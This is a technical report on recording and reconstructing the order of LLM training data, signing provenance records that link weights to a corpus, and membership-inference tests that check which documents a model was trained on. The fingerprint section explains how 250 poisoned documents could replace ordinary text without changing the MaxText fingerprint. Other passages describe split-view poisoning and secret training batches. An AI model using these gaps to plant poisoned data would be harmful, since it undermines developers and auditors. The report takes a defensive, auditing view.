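A naive loader splits the sequences among the processors before shuffling. With two processors, one gets sequences 1 to 6 and shuffles them into the order 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. The other gets 7 to 12 and shuffles them into the order 10, 7, 11, 8, 12, 9. Each then contributes three sequences to every batch. With three processors, each shuffles four sequences and contributes two.

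| Method | Processors | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, then shuffle | 2 | 4, 1, 5, 10, 7, 11 | 2, 6, 3, 8, 12, 9 |
| Split, then shuffle | 3 | 3, 1, 7, 5, 11, 9 | 4, 2, 8, 6, 12, 10 |
| Shuffle, then split | 2 or 3 | 5, 10, 2, 7, 12, 4 | 9, 1, 6, 11, 3, 8 |

With the same documents, seed and batch size, adding a processor to the naive loader replaces sequences 4 and 10 in the first batch with 3 and 9. A better loader shuffles all the sequences once and then assigns those in each batch to the processors in turn, so adding a processor doesn't change which sequences are in the batch. For example, with two processors, one gets sequences 5, 2 and 12 and the other gets 10, 7 and 4. With three, they get 5 and 7, 10 and 12, and 2 and 4.

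In some software, the order of the data depends on the size of the cluster. MosaicML's Streaming library divides the data into sections for shuffling, and the number of sections depends on a value that defaults to 64 times the number of machines in the first launch. Two people who start the same run on two and four machines would use values of 128 and 256, so they shouldn't expect the same order unless they both set the same value themselves.

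### Index maps for Pythia and BigScience

EleutherAI and BigScience, the research collaboration behind the BLOOM model, both used software based on NVIDIA's Megatron library. NVIDIA's *datasets package* explains how it finds the text for each training sequence with three lists:

- The document index lists the documents in shuffled order, with repeats if the run makes several passes through the data.
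- The sample index gives the starting point of each sequence, as a position in the document index and a number of tokens to skip.
- The shuffle index lists the sequences in the order in which the model receives them.

In NVIDIA's example, which counts from zero and uses sequences of 1,024 tokens, the shuffle index begins with 4, so the model receives sequence 4 first. In the sample index, that sequence starts 300 tokens into the document at position 5 of the document index, which is document 5. The next sequence starts 24 tokens into the document at position 6, which is document 8. Document 5 is 1,300 tokens long, so the model's first sequence is the last 1,000 tokens of document 5 followed by the first 24 of document 8.

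The example makes three passes through five documents and shuffles all 15 entries together, so document 8 comes up twice before any other document appears. The number of passes depends on how long the developer plans to train, so with this method, planning a longer run can change the first batch even if the seed stays the same.

Along with Pythia's pre-shuffled token files, EleutherAI released a script that prints the contents of any batch. It later published *Pile Preshuffled Seeds*, a set of index maps for the ten data orders in the PolyPythias study. The three maps for each seed take up about 2.8 gigabytes. They contain numbers rather than text, so EleutherAI can distribute them without distributing the books in the Pile. But they work only with the exact tokenised file they were made for.

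The dataset card's instructions allow users to download either the standard or the deduplicated Pile, but the maps can fit only one of them. The file sizes indicate that it is the standard Pile. At four bytes per entry, the 649-megabyte shuffle index covers about 162 million sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 332 billion tokens. That is close to the 334 billion tokens in the standard Pile and far from the 207 billion in the deduplicated version. The file names all give the base seed, 1234, so only the folder names show which of the ten runs an order belongs to.

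An outsider also needs to know where training stopped. The Pythia models trained for 143,000 updates of 1,024 sequences each, or about 300 billion tokens. Training on the standard Pile therefore left about a tenth of it unused. *Pythia* acknowledges this and urges researchers to use the supplied loader when they count training data.

The data order and the starting weights can have separate seeds. EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* lists three models in which only the data order changed and three in which only the starting weights changed. Recording a seed without noting what it controls may not be enough to repeat a run.

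BigScience published the index files from the training of a 13-billion-parameter English model. The software created them when the run first started, so they record the order directly, and nobody has to trust that a newer version of the code would reproduce it. But the accompanying note identifies the dataset only as the English part of the OSCAR web corpus, stored in a particular folder on a French supercomputer, so an outsider without that copy can't look up the text the index files refer to.

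### Ai2's file lists and global index

Ai2 distributes the data for its OLMo models as token files, with a "mix file" that lists them in order. *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, a guide to using the files with Google's MaxText training library, names one mix file for Olmo 3's pretraining and another for a later stage. Numbering the sequences in this order gives each one a fixed identifier.

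OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader* shows how Ai2's software turns these numbers into batches. The software adds the seed to the number of the current pass, uses the sum to start a random number generator, and shuffles the whole list. It then drops any sequences at the end that don't fill a batch, cuts the list into batches, and splits each batch among the processors. As in the last row of the toy example, the number of processors doesn't affect which sequences are in a batch.

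The software saves the shuffled list, called the global index, at four bytes per sequence. The index would take up about 2.9 gigabytes for the 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's full mix, cut into sequences of 8,192 tokens. Ai2 published the global index for the first pass of the original OLMo-7B, along with a tool for inspecting the tokens in a chosen batch. The tool is in the *OLMo* repository, which Ai2 has since declared inactive and replaced with OLMo-core.

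The global index contains no information about the text. Its file name includes the seed, the pass and the number of sequences, so two different datasets of the same size would have the same index. It is useful only together with the mix file and hashes of the token files.

Banaei and colleagues used this kind of record. They had 16 GPUs, whereas Ai2 had run the second stage on 256. They computed the order of all 12,570,760 sequences from Ai2's published settings, its token files and seed 42. The run's 23,852 updates used the first 97.1% of those sequences. After training, the saved index matched their calculation exactly. Detailed logs survived for the last 5,852 updates, and every row also matched.

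These checks show that the new run followed the reconstructed order. The evidence that Ai2's original run did so is less direct, because the settings stored in Ai2's checkpoints don't identify the version of the training code. The published settings can also differ from the values the code applies. The published settings file gives 0.00001 for one term in the error calculation, but the version of the code that Banaei and colleagues used ignores that value and applies 0.0001.

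### Open-1B's single stream

Donaghy and colleagues define Open-1B's training data as one long stream of sequences that depends only on the seed and the corpus manifests. Three kinds of random number generator determine the stream:

- One generator for the whole run chooses which source supplies the next document, according to the planned mixture.
- For each source and each pass, another generator shuffles the source's files.
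- Within each file, a third generator shuffles the documents.

The seeds for the second and third generators include a SHA-256 hash of the source's name. Python's built-in hash function would have been a poor choice because it can give a different result each time the program starts.

The software defines the stream before dividing it among the processors. With *R* processors, processor *r* takes every sequence whose number leaves a remainder of *r* when divided by *R*. Gensyn could therefore change the size of the cluster after a hardware failure without changing the data.

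Donaghy and colleagues contrast this with conventional loaders, whose order they say changes with the number of processors. That is true of the naive loader above, but not of OLMo-core. OLMo-core and Open-1B differ more in how easily an outsider can start in the middle. With OLMo-core's global index, anyone can look up batch 50,000 directly. Open-1B's stream depends on every earlier choice of source and on the text left over from earlier documents, so Gensyn saves a small record of the stream's state. The record includes how many documents have been used from each source, which pass through each source is under way, the state of the first generator and the unfinished sequence.

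### A fingerprint that leaves out the text

MaxText's loader for Ai2's token files computes a "fingerprint" of the dataset. The result begins with "sha256:", so it could easily pass for a hash of the data. The MaxText code shows that it isn't one. The function `compute_fingerprint` hashes the following information:

- The version of the index format
- The sequence length
- The number format of the tokens
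- The name of the tokeniser
- The path and token count of each file, in order

The function doesn't read any of the text. For Ai2's files, the software calculates the token count by dividing the file size by the number of bytes per token. If somebody replaced a 1,000-token article with 1,000 tokens of something else, the file size and the fingerprint would stay the same. An attacker could replace ordinary text with the 250 poisoned documents from the experiment by Souly and colleagues without changing the fingerprint, as long as both had the same number of tokens.

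Two people with the same bytes would also get different fingerprints if they stored the data in different online folders, because the fingerprint depends on the file paths, which include the folder name.

Neither problem is a bug, because the fingerprint is meant for checking restarts. According to a comment in the code, it covers "the fields a restart must preserve". If a file went missing or the list changed order, the sequence numbers would shift, and a restarted run would continue with the wrong batches without any error message. Comparing the fingerprints before and after a restart can catch that mistake. For verification, a developer would need to replace each path with a SHA-256 hash of the file's contents. Computing the hashes would require reading all the data once, about 24 terabytes for Olmo 3's full mix.

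### What breaks a record

**Restarts.** Large training runs rarely finish in one launch. If a run with a checkpoint at update 1,000 crashes at update 1,400, it repeats 400 updates, and the logs list them twice. Only the second set contributes to the final weights. The software also has to resume at the right position in the data. MaxText calculates that position from the latest checkpoint, so if someone gives it the wrong checkpoint folder, the data start again from the beginning.

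A restart can also make the settings file inaccurate. If the seed in the settings differs from the one in the checkpoint, OLMo-core logs a warning and uses the checkpoint's seed. Someone who reads only the settings file would reconstruct the wrong order. OLMo-core normally stops if the dataset's fingerprint has changed, but a developer can turn this check off.

Changing the batch size when a run restarts can repeat data. Suppose a run has used five batches of four sequences and restarts with batches of six. OLMo-core divides 20 by 6, rounds down to 3 batches and continues after sequence 18, so the model trains on sequences 19 and 20 twice. A complete record therefore lists the batch size and the position in the data at every launch.

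Developers sometimes skip batches of data on purpose when the model's error suddenly jumps. While training PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, Google dealt with such jumps by going back about 100 updates and skipping 200 to 500 batches. The seed and the code don't record these skips, so an outsider who rebuilt the order from those alone would have the wrong batch for every update after the first skip.

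A seed produces the same order only if the random number generator and the shuffling code stay the same. A newer version of NumPy, the Python library that Ai2's software uses for shuffling, isn't guaranteed to give the same results. Banaei and colleagues kept NumPy and the rest of their software at fixed versions. Publishing the shuffled list avoids the problem, and the list for the stage they repeated would take up only about 50 megabytes.

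A second pass through a corpus may not repeat the sequences from the first. EleutherAI trained the deduplicated Pythia models on about one and a half passes, and *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) notes that the second pass used the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences. A document that fitted inside one sequence in the first pass may be split across two in the second.

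Each stage of training uses its own data in its own order. Ai2 ran the second stage of OLMo 2 1B three times on the same data, with seeds 42, 666 and 42069. According to Banaei and colleagues, the weights that users download by default don't match the final weights of any of these runs. Ai2 labels the runs "ingredients", which suggests that it combined their weights. If so, a full record must include all three orders and the method of combining the weights.

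Reinforcement learning is even harder to record. In the last stages of Ai2's recipe for the assistant version of the model, the model writes 16 answers to each of 48 prompts, and the software scores the answers and updates the weights. The answers are training data that doesn't exist before the run. The model also writes them while other parts of the training continue, so repeating the run with the same seed may not reproduce them, and the developer would have to save every answer.

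### Rebuilding an order in practice

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) needed the training order of several Pythia and OLMo models for a statistical test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. They thank Jiacheng Liu and Pete Walsh, both co-authors of Ai2's OLMo 2 report, for help reconstructing the OLMo training data. They don't specify what help they needed, but the acknowledgement suggests that the public files were not straightforward to use, even for specialists at Stanford.

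A published order can also belong to the wrong model. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* left out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because its checkpoints might not match the data order. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues later gave strong evidence that the version labelled as deduplicated had trained on the standard Pile. Inspecting the index files alone would not have revealed the mistake, because they held a valid order for a different run.

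A dishonest developer could exploit the same weakness by adding a few secret batches during training, leaving them out of the record, and publishing a working seed and index. An outsider could rebuild every declared batch and find nothing wrong. To detect the extra batches, the outsider would have to compare the record with the weights.

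## Signed records that name both the data and the weights

To compare a data-order record with the weights, a tester has to know which record the developer vouches for. Developers usually publish the corpus, the order and the weights in different places and at different times, so if a test finds a mismatch, the developer can reply that the tester used the wrong version. A signed record is a short statement that identifies each item by its hash and carries the developer's digital signature, which rules out that reply.

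### How a signature ties a statement to a signer

The signer's private and public keys are two linked numbers. Signing software hashes the statement and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

RSA, an older but still common signing method, can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the statement's hash is 8. The signer raises 8 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 2, as the signature. To check it, an outsider raises 2 to the power of 3 and gets 8, which matches the hash. If somebody changes a word and the hash becomes 9, the check fails. A forger could find a signature for 9 by trying all 33 possibilities, but real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, which leaves too many possibilities to try.

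A valid signature doesn't show who owns the key that made it. To show that a key is its own, a developer can post the public key on its website or get a certificate from an outside authority that confirms the owner. Either way, anyone who steals a long-lived private key can sign as the developer. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the training software proves its identity with a login token and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log keeps the signature and certificate, so people can still check them after the certificate expires.

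### A minimal record

A record for an invented model might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | SHA-256 4f1c…09e2 | The files that the claim is about |
| Corpus manifest | SHA-256 a83b…771d | The documents, byte for byte |
| Data-order record | SHA-256 06d9…c4f5 | The sequence of batches |
| Code | Git commit 91be…30aa | The training program and its settings |
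| Date | 20 November 2026 | When the signer says they made the claim |
| Signer | releases@lab.example | Who answers for it |

The signed record also needs a sentence that connects the items, such as "These weights are the result of training on this corpus, in this order, with this code, and on no other data." Without "and on no other data", the statement would still be true if the developer had secretly added documents.

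A model trained in several stages needs a record for each stage, including the hash of the weights it started from. Names aren't enough to identify those weights. In the Soofi S run, Droste and colleagues trained a last annealing stage (one with a falling learning rate) for 11,920 updates, saw no clear benefit and discarded its checkpoints. Someone who read only "final annealing checkpoint" could easily pick the wrong weights, but a hash would identify the right ones.

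Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose also recording the versions of the software libraries, the type of chip and its drivers, the random seeds, the start and end times, and a checksum of the training logs. Anyone who wants to repeat the run exactly will need most of these.

The timing of the signature also matters. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication. Someone could also alter the weights during training. In *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the security engineer Mihai Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training by tampering with a checkpoint from which the run then restarted. Signing each checkpoint would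 have exposed the change, provided that the software checked the signature before restarting. A careful developer would also sign the manifest and the data order before training starts, so that nobody could suspect them of choosing either one afterwards to fit the weights.

### Formats that could carry the record

**OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS)** is the format built for models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in a model with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The format has no working field for training data. However, the signing software treats a model as a folder of files, so a developer could put the minimal record in the same folder as the weights and sign everything together. Existing tools would detect any later change to the record or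 the weights, but they wouldn't interpret the record, so a person or another program would have to read it.

**in-toto and SLSA.** An in-toto statement pairs a list of files and their hashes, called the subject, with a claim about them, called the predicate. OMS uses this structure for its list of files. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source code to users, defines a predicate for provenance, meaning how a file was produced. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025, adds rules for managing source code (SLSA, 2025).

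The minimal record fits the provenance format well. The weights are the subject. The `resolvedDependencies` field can hold the hashes of the manifest, the data-order record and the code, and other fields hold the start and finish times. But SLSA requires only a "best effort" at a complete list of dependencies, even at Level 3, the highest level for builds. So leaving out a dataset might not break the rules, and the developer would have to add the "no other data" sentence separately.

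SLSA also relies on a trusted platform to run the build and fill in the provenance. For ordinary software, the platform can be an outside service such as GitHub, which makes it harder for the software's author to lie. But a laboratory that trains a model on its own cluster fills in its own provenance, and SLSA explicitly does not cover organisations that intentionally produce malicious software.

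**Croissant** is a format for describing a dataset's files, structure, licence and origins. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), which defines version 1.1, makes SHA-256 hashes optional but strongly recommends them for datasets with version numbers. A Croissant description with a hash for every file could serve as the corpus manifest, and the signed record could include the hash of that description. Publishers should check the hash values. In the specification's opening example, the two fields labelled "sha256" hold 32 hexadecimal digits each, half the length of a SHA-256 hash, so software that checked them would reject both files.

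**SPDX and CycloneDX** are formats for a "bill of materials", an inventory of the parts in a piece of software. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, added profiles for AI models and datasets. Its `trainedOn` relationship links a model to a dataset, and both entries can carry hashes. The version of SPDX that became an international standard in 2021 has neither profile. In CycloneDX, a model's entry can contain a model card that points to its datasets. Tan and colleagues use CycloneDX 1.6 for facts about the release, such as file formats and scan results, and put the training claims in signed in-toto statements.

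| Format | Main subject | Can it link weights to a corpus? |
|---|---|---|
| OMS | The files of a model | Only if the developer signs a separate record with them |
| SLSA provenance | How somebody produced a file | Yes, but the list of inputs may be incomplete |
| Croissant | A dataset | No, it describes only the dataset |
| SPDX 3.0 | An inventory of parts | Yes, with `trainedOn` |
| CycloneDX | An inventory of parts | Yes, through the model card |

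An SPDX or CycloneDX inventory doesn't commit anyone to its contents until someone signs it. A CycloneDX file can contain its own signature, while SPDX users normally sign the file separately. A newer proposal, an Internet-Draft by Sharif, includes signatures for both training corpora and weights, but it isn't a standard, and anyone can submit an Internet-Draft.

### What developers sign today

Signing weights is becoming more common. The Coalition for Secure AI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that IBM and Cohere have also adopted signing. These signatures let a user confirm that a file is the one the company released, but they don't link the file to a training dataset.

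No major open model is widely known to have a signed record that names both its weights and its data by hash. A developer may have published one in its own format, but the standard tools don't yet produce one by default. In July 2026, Maruseac listed as future work both signing datasets and recording which data trained a model. OMS was then at version 1.1, with 1.2 due soon. Tan and colleagues find that developers rarely bind their training claims to the files cryptographically.

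Open developers already publish many of the parts of such a record. Droste and colleagues give the public identifier of each data source for Soofi S. A hash of each source would also identify its exact bytes, which the identifier alone doesn't do. For a model like Olmo 3, which has public token files, file lists and code, computing the hashes and signing the record would take very little work compared with training.

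The tools' designers still disagree about how to store several signed claims about one model. In the GitHub proposal *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues that the signature on the weights should not cover other claims, because adding a security report later would then invalidate the signature. But a hosting site could then delete the training record, and the weights would still pass their check. To address this, ralphbean says users should refuse models that lack the records they require. OpenSSF is working on a single file for all the claims, but if the file simply listed one claim per line, somebody could still delete a line.

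### Logs that everyone can see

A developer can sign two different records. Suppose the developer gives auditors a manifest that omits 250 poisoned documents and gives other users one that includes them. Both signatures are valid, and nobody will notice unless the two groups compare what they received.

Website security had a similar problem. A hacked certificate authority could issue a valid certificate for Google's website to a criminal, and Google might never see it. Certificate transparency, developed after such an attack in 2011, requires authorities to enter their certificates in public logs. Browsers such as Chrome reject certificates without proof of logging, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request.

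Carlini and colleagues suggested the same approach for web-scale datasets as a future direction but didn't build it. Their hash checks against split-view poisoning rely on the maintainer being honest and giving everyone the same list. A compromised maintainer could send one victim a list that includes poisoned images and their correct hashes, and the check would pass. If downloading software accepted only publicly logged lists, the maintainer would have to log the poisoned list too, and anyone could see two lists for the same version of the dataset.

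The log must be append-only, so its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without being caught. Logs achieve this with a growing Merkle tree. In the earlier toy tree, the first four entries had the combined hash 08, and the root for all eight was 50. Suppose an outsider saved 08 when the log had only four entries. Later, the operator sends 18, the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The outsider calculates 3 × 8 + 7 × 18 = 150, whose last two digits match the current root, so the first four entries haven't changed. With real hashes, the proof needs a few dozen values at most, even for a log with a billion entries.

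An operator could still keep two logs and show each to different people. To catch this, outsiders have to compare the roots they receive, or rely on independent witnesses who sign each root after checking that it extends the last one.

Sigstore already runs a public log for software and model signatures. A company that monitors the log can see when a rogue insider releases a model in its name. Sigstore's makers want the log to prevent such releases, but it can only reveal them. A log for datasets should also show each dataset's name, version and manifest hash in readable form, so that outsiders can spot two manifests for one version. The log doesn't need to contain the documents, so it would also work for confidential datasets.

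Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, which introduces the log's current software, warns that Sigstore will eventually shut down its 2025 log after starting a new one. Because logs can go offline, developers should store the proof of logging beside the weights, where people can still check it years later.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody who controlled the signer's key or account signed this exact statement, and that nobody has changed it since. It can't prove that the training happened as claimed. The date is also only the signer's claim, although a log entry can show that the record existed by a certain time.

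The Coalition for Secure AI includes this limit in its standard wording, which ends every claim with "as attested by identity A". An outsider can check each hash in the record against the files, but matching hashes don't show that the weights are "the result of training on" the data. Users can learn from a signed claim only that the producer said the model was trained on a particular dataset, although the coalition's paper suggests elsewhere that they can learn whether it was.

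If a developer left secret training documents out of the record, every hash would still match and the signature would still be valid. An honest developer could also attach the wrong manifest by mistake. Training software that hashes the files as it reads them would prevent most of these mistakes, but a dishonest developer can change the software.

The record is still useful because it fixes the claim before anyone tests it. Without one, a developer whose model fails a test can blame a later change to the dataset, point to a different version or produce a new data order, rather than explain why the signed weights don't follow from the signed files. As long as somebody keeps the data, the claim can also be tested with methods that don't exist yet, so a developer who wants to lie has to commit to a false account without knowing what tests it will have to pass.

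A record would also have helped in cases where nobody meant to deceive. If EleutherAI had signed one for the original pythia-14m, anyone who downloaded the replacement in 2026 could have seen immediately that the weights had changed and that the old ones came from the deduplicated Pile.

The Coalition for Secure AI expects users to trust a signer less after a false claim, which matters to a company with a reputation but hardly to an anonymous account. It also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which is hard to accept because a signed record that turned out to be false would be good evidence against the producer.

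### What disclosure rules ask for

Three sets of rules ask developers to describe their training data, and none of them requires hashes or a signed link to the weights.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, asks for the names of large public datasets, broad size ranges, and a list of the most heavily used web domains, which for most companies means the top 10% by amount of content. An outsider couldn't use the list to tell whether a particular page was in the corpus.

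California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, applies to generative AI systems offered to people in the state. Developers must post a high-level summary that covers the sources of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be a general range), the collection dates, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material.

The **Open Source AI Definition**, a voluntary standard that the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024, requires developers to release the weights and the code, list all public training data and say where to get it. They must also describe the data well enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, but they don't have to release data they can't legally share. Because an equivalent system can have different weights, a developer can meet the definition without giving outsiders any way to confirm that the released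 weights came from the listed data.

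## Testing whether a given document was trained on

A signed record commits a developer to a claim about which documents it used. To check whether training included them, an outsider has to look for traces of them in the weights. Training on a document usually makes a model slightly better at predicting it. Membership inference is guessing, from a model's behaviour, whether a given document was in its training data. Documents in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members.

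In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied how to tell whether a given record was used to train a classifier, including classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial training services. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, and confirming that someone's record is in such a dataset can reveal private information. Researchers therefore call these methods attacks, but an auditor can also use them to check a developer's claim about its training data.

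### Two kinds of error

A membership test compares two hypotheses about a document *x*. Under the null hypothesis, the developer trained the model without *x*. Under the alternative, the training included it. The tester computes a score and declares *x* a member if the score passes a threshold. Two rates describe how well this works:

- The false-positive rate is the probability of declaring *x* a member when the model trained without it.
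- The true-positive rate is the probability of declaring *x* a member when the model trained on it.

A looser threshold catches more members (documents that were trained on) but also wrongly flags more non-members. Researchers often summarise a test's performance across all thresholds with one number, the AUC, which is the probability that the test gives a random member a higher membership score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test with an AUC of 0.7 may still catch very few members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

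Most of this research is designed for cases where a writer accuses a company of using a book without permission, so a false positive is a false accusation. With a published corpus, the developer instead says that it used the document, and the auditor suspects that it didn't. A false positive then helps a dishonest developer, while a false negative casts doubt on an honest one.

### Three scores

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compare five scores built from these probabilities, including the following three. For a document *x* with tokens *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ:

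- **Loss** is the model's average surprise at the text: *L*(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁). Training lowers it, so a low loss suggests membership.
- **Reference-based loss** subtracts the loss under a second model that hasn't trained on *x*: *L*(*x*; *M*) − *L*(*x*; *M*ref).
- **Min-K% Prob** averages −log *p* over only the *K*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. An unseen text is more likely to contain a few very surprising words.

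Take the sentence "The ferry left at dawn", with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Token | Tested model | −log *p* | Reference model | −log *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| ferry | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| left | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| at | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| dawn | 0.04 | 3.22 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Average | | 2.62 | | 3.08 |

The loss is 2.62 and the reference-based score is 2.62 − 3.08 = −0.46. With *K* = 40, Min-K% Prob averages the losses of the two least likely tokens, "ferry" and "dawn", which gives (4.61 + 3.22)/2 = 3.91.

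A tester who counts any text with a loss below 3 as training data could misclassify a cliché, because almost any model predicts clichés well, whether or not it trained on that particular copy. Comparing the loss with a reference model's loss corrects for this, provided that the reference model trained on similar text without the document in question. Such models are hard to find, because developers who collect web text separately end up with many of the same pages. Duan and colleagues tried several reference models, and most worked poorly.

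### Misleading early results

Early tests on large language models had reported AUCs above 0.7. WikiMIA, a popular test set, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events after 2023 as non-members. The two groups differ in dates, names and topics as well as membership.

Duan and colleagues removed this difference by using the Pile's own training and test splits, which come from the same sources and period. They tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and no score reached an AUC of 0.6 in any type of text except code from GitHub. When they replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles from August 2023 onwards, the same scores seemed to work much better. These are the AUCs for the largest deduplicated model:

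| Score | Non-members from the Pile's test split | Newer non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference-based loss | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.719 |

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that a tester could beat published attacks on such datasets without using the model. On WikiMIA, at a 5% false-positive rate, the best published attack caught 43.2% of members, while a simple classifier that looked only at which words each text contained caught 94.7%. For a collection of scientific papers, they guessed that a paper was a member if everything it cited dated from before 2022. This caught 10.6% of members with no false positives, while the published attack caught 5.9% at a 1% false-positive rate. They beat the best published result on all eight datasets they examined, though by less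 than one percentage point on three.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, compared Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation split with Wikipedia text from after 2023. The Pythia models had trained on neither set, yet Min-K% Prob picked out the older text as training data ("members") with an AUC of 0.7.

### Results since 2025

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether better methods would improve on these weak scores. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, they trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They used LiRA, a method that involves training many reference models on random halves of a pool of documents. For each document, LiRA compares the tested model's loss with the losses of the reference models that were trained on the document and of those that weren't.

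With 128 reference models, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size when the models were trained for one pass over a typical amount of data. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Training for two passes over half the data instead raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744 for a model with 44 million parameters. Of the 1,000 documents most confidently identified as members of one model's training set, 287 were non-members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing.

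*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 membership inference attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers matched texts that were in the training data with texts that were not, by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. Two methods reached the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, divides the loss by the text's compressed size. Without this matching, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down.

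Curated mathematics problems were an exception. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the more effective attacks averaged 0.88 for OLMo 2, and the five best averaged 0.97 and 0.99 for the two Olmo 3 models. An auditor could therefore test with some confidence whether a developer trained on a declared set of this kind. Mathematical web pages were no easier to detect than other text.

Banaei and colleagues came closest to the ideal experiment by repeating an OLMo 2 training stage with added documents. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and tossed a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert. Ai2's original run provided the same model without the insertions. Among 4,832 pairs in which the documents were new to the model and the chosen one was inserted once, the inserted document gained more than its partner 85.4% of the time.

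This small average gain was rarely enough to identify an individual training document. Even with Ai2's original run as the reference, the AUC was 0.767, and the test identified only 3.8% of training documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. Dividing each score by an estimate of its noise raised the share identified to 8.8%. Without a reference model, loss reached an AUC of 0.519 and Min-K% Prob reached 0.527.

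The detection rate depended heavily on the type of document and the number of copies. With a separate threshold for each type, the test detected 52.0% of posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. For papers inserted eight times, the rate rose to 79%, although that figure is based on only about 100 pairs. After further training to turn the model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained, so an auditor can also look for traces in the finished assistant.

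### The missing counterfactual

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders can't measure the test's false-positive rate for a commercial model. That rate is how often the test would wrongly identify a document as training data if the developer had trained the model without it. Measuring it requires training such models, but outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the exact training method, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

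Testers usually score other documents that the model hasn't seen and count the false alarms, but this doesn't measure the false-positive rate for the document being tested. Suppose that half of all models trained without that document would give it a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 1, while every other unseen document always gets a loss of 1. A tester who declares membership when the loss is below 0.5 would find no false alarms among thousands of other documents, yet the false-positive rate for the tested document is 50%.

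Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts can fail too. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have written about "Leo Osborne". Once the books were published, encyclopedias, reviews and news articles mentioned Harry Potter, so a model trained on those but not on the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version.

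The argument concerns models with secret training data. It is somewhat weaker when the developer publishes the corpus and the code, because an auditor can then train a reference model without the document. Banaei and colleagues used a reference model that had trained without their documents, and a run with a different random seed worked almost as well, with an AUC of 0.745. However, an auditor who trains a reference model from the published recipe assumes that the rest of the recipe is accurate. If the developer secretly changed other data, the two models will differ for reasons unrelated to the document.

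Related documents can cause the same problem. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, training on the inserted papers also made the model better at predicting scientific papers it had never trained on. The log-probability of those papers rose by 0.0421 per token, while training on a paper itself added only 0.0232. Anyone who compared the two models without also testing similar papers outside the training data could easily have mistaken this general improvement for the effect of training on a particular paper.

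Another reply is to control the errors across a list of identifications. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes limiting the expected share of non-members among the documents a tester identifies as training data. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) does this by comparing each candidate with known non-members. The guarantee depends on those non-members resembling the candidates, so the original difficulty remains. The limit can also leave few documents to report. When Banaei and colleagues set a 5% limit and half the candidates were members, they identified no documents with their basic score. With the noise-adjusted version, they identified 54 of the 4,832 members, along with about 3 non-members.

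Zhang and colleagues accept three other kinds of evidence: random strings that a data owner planted before publication, statistical watermarks in the text, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word.

### Pooling many documents

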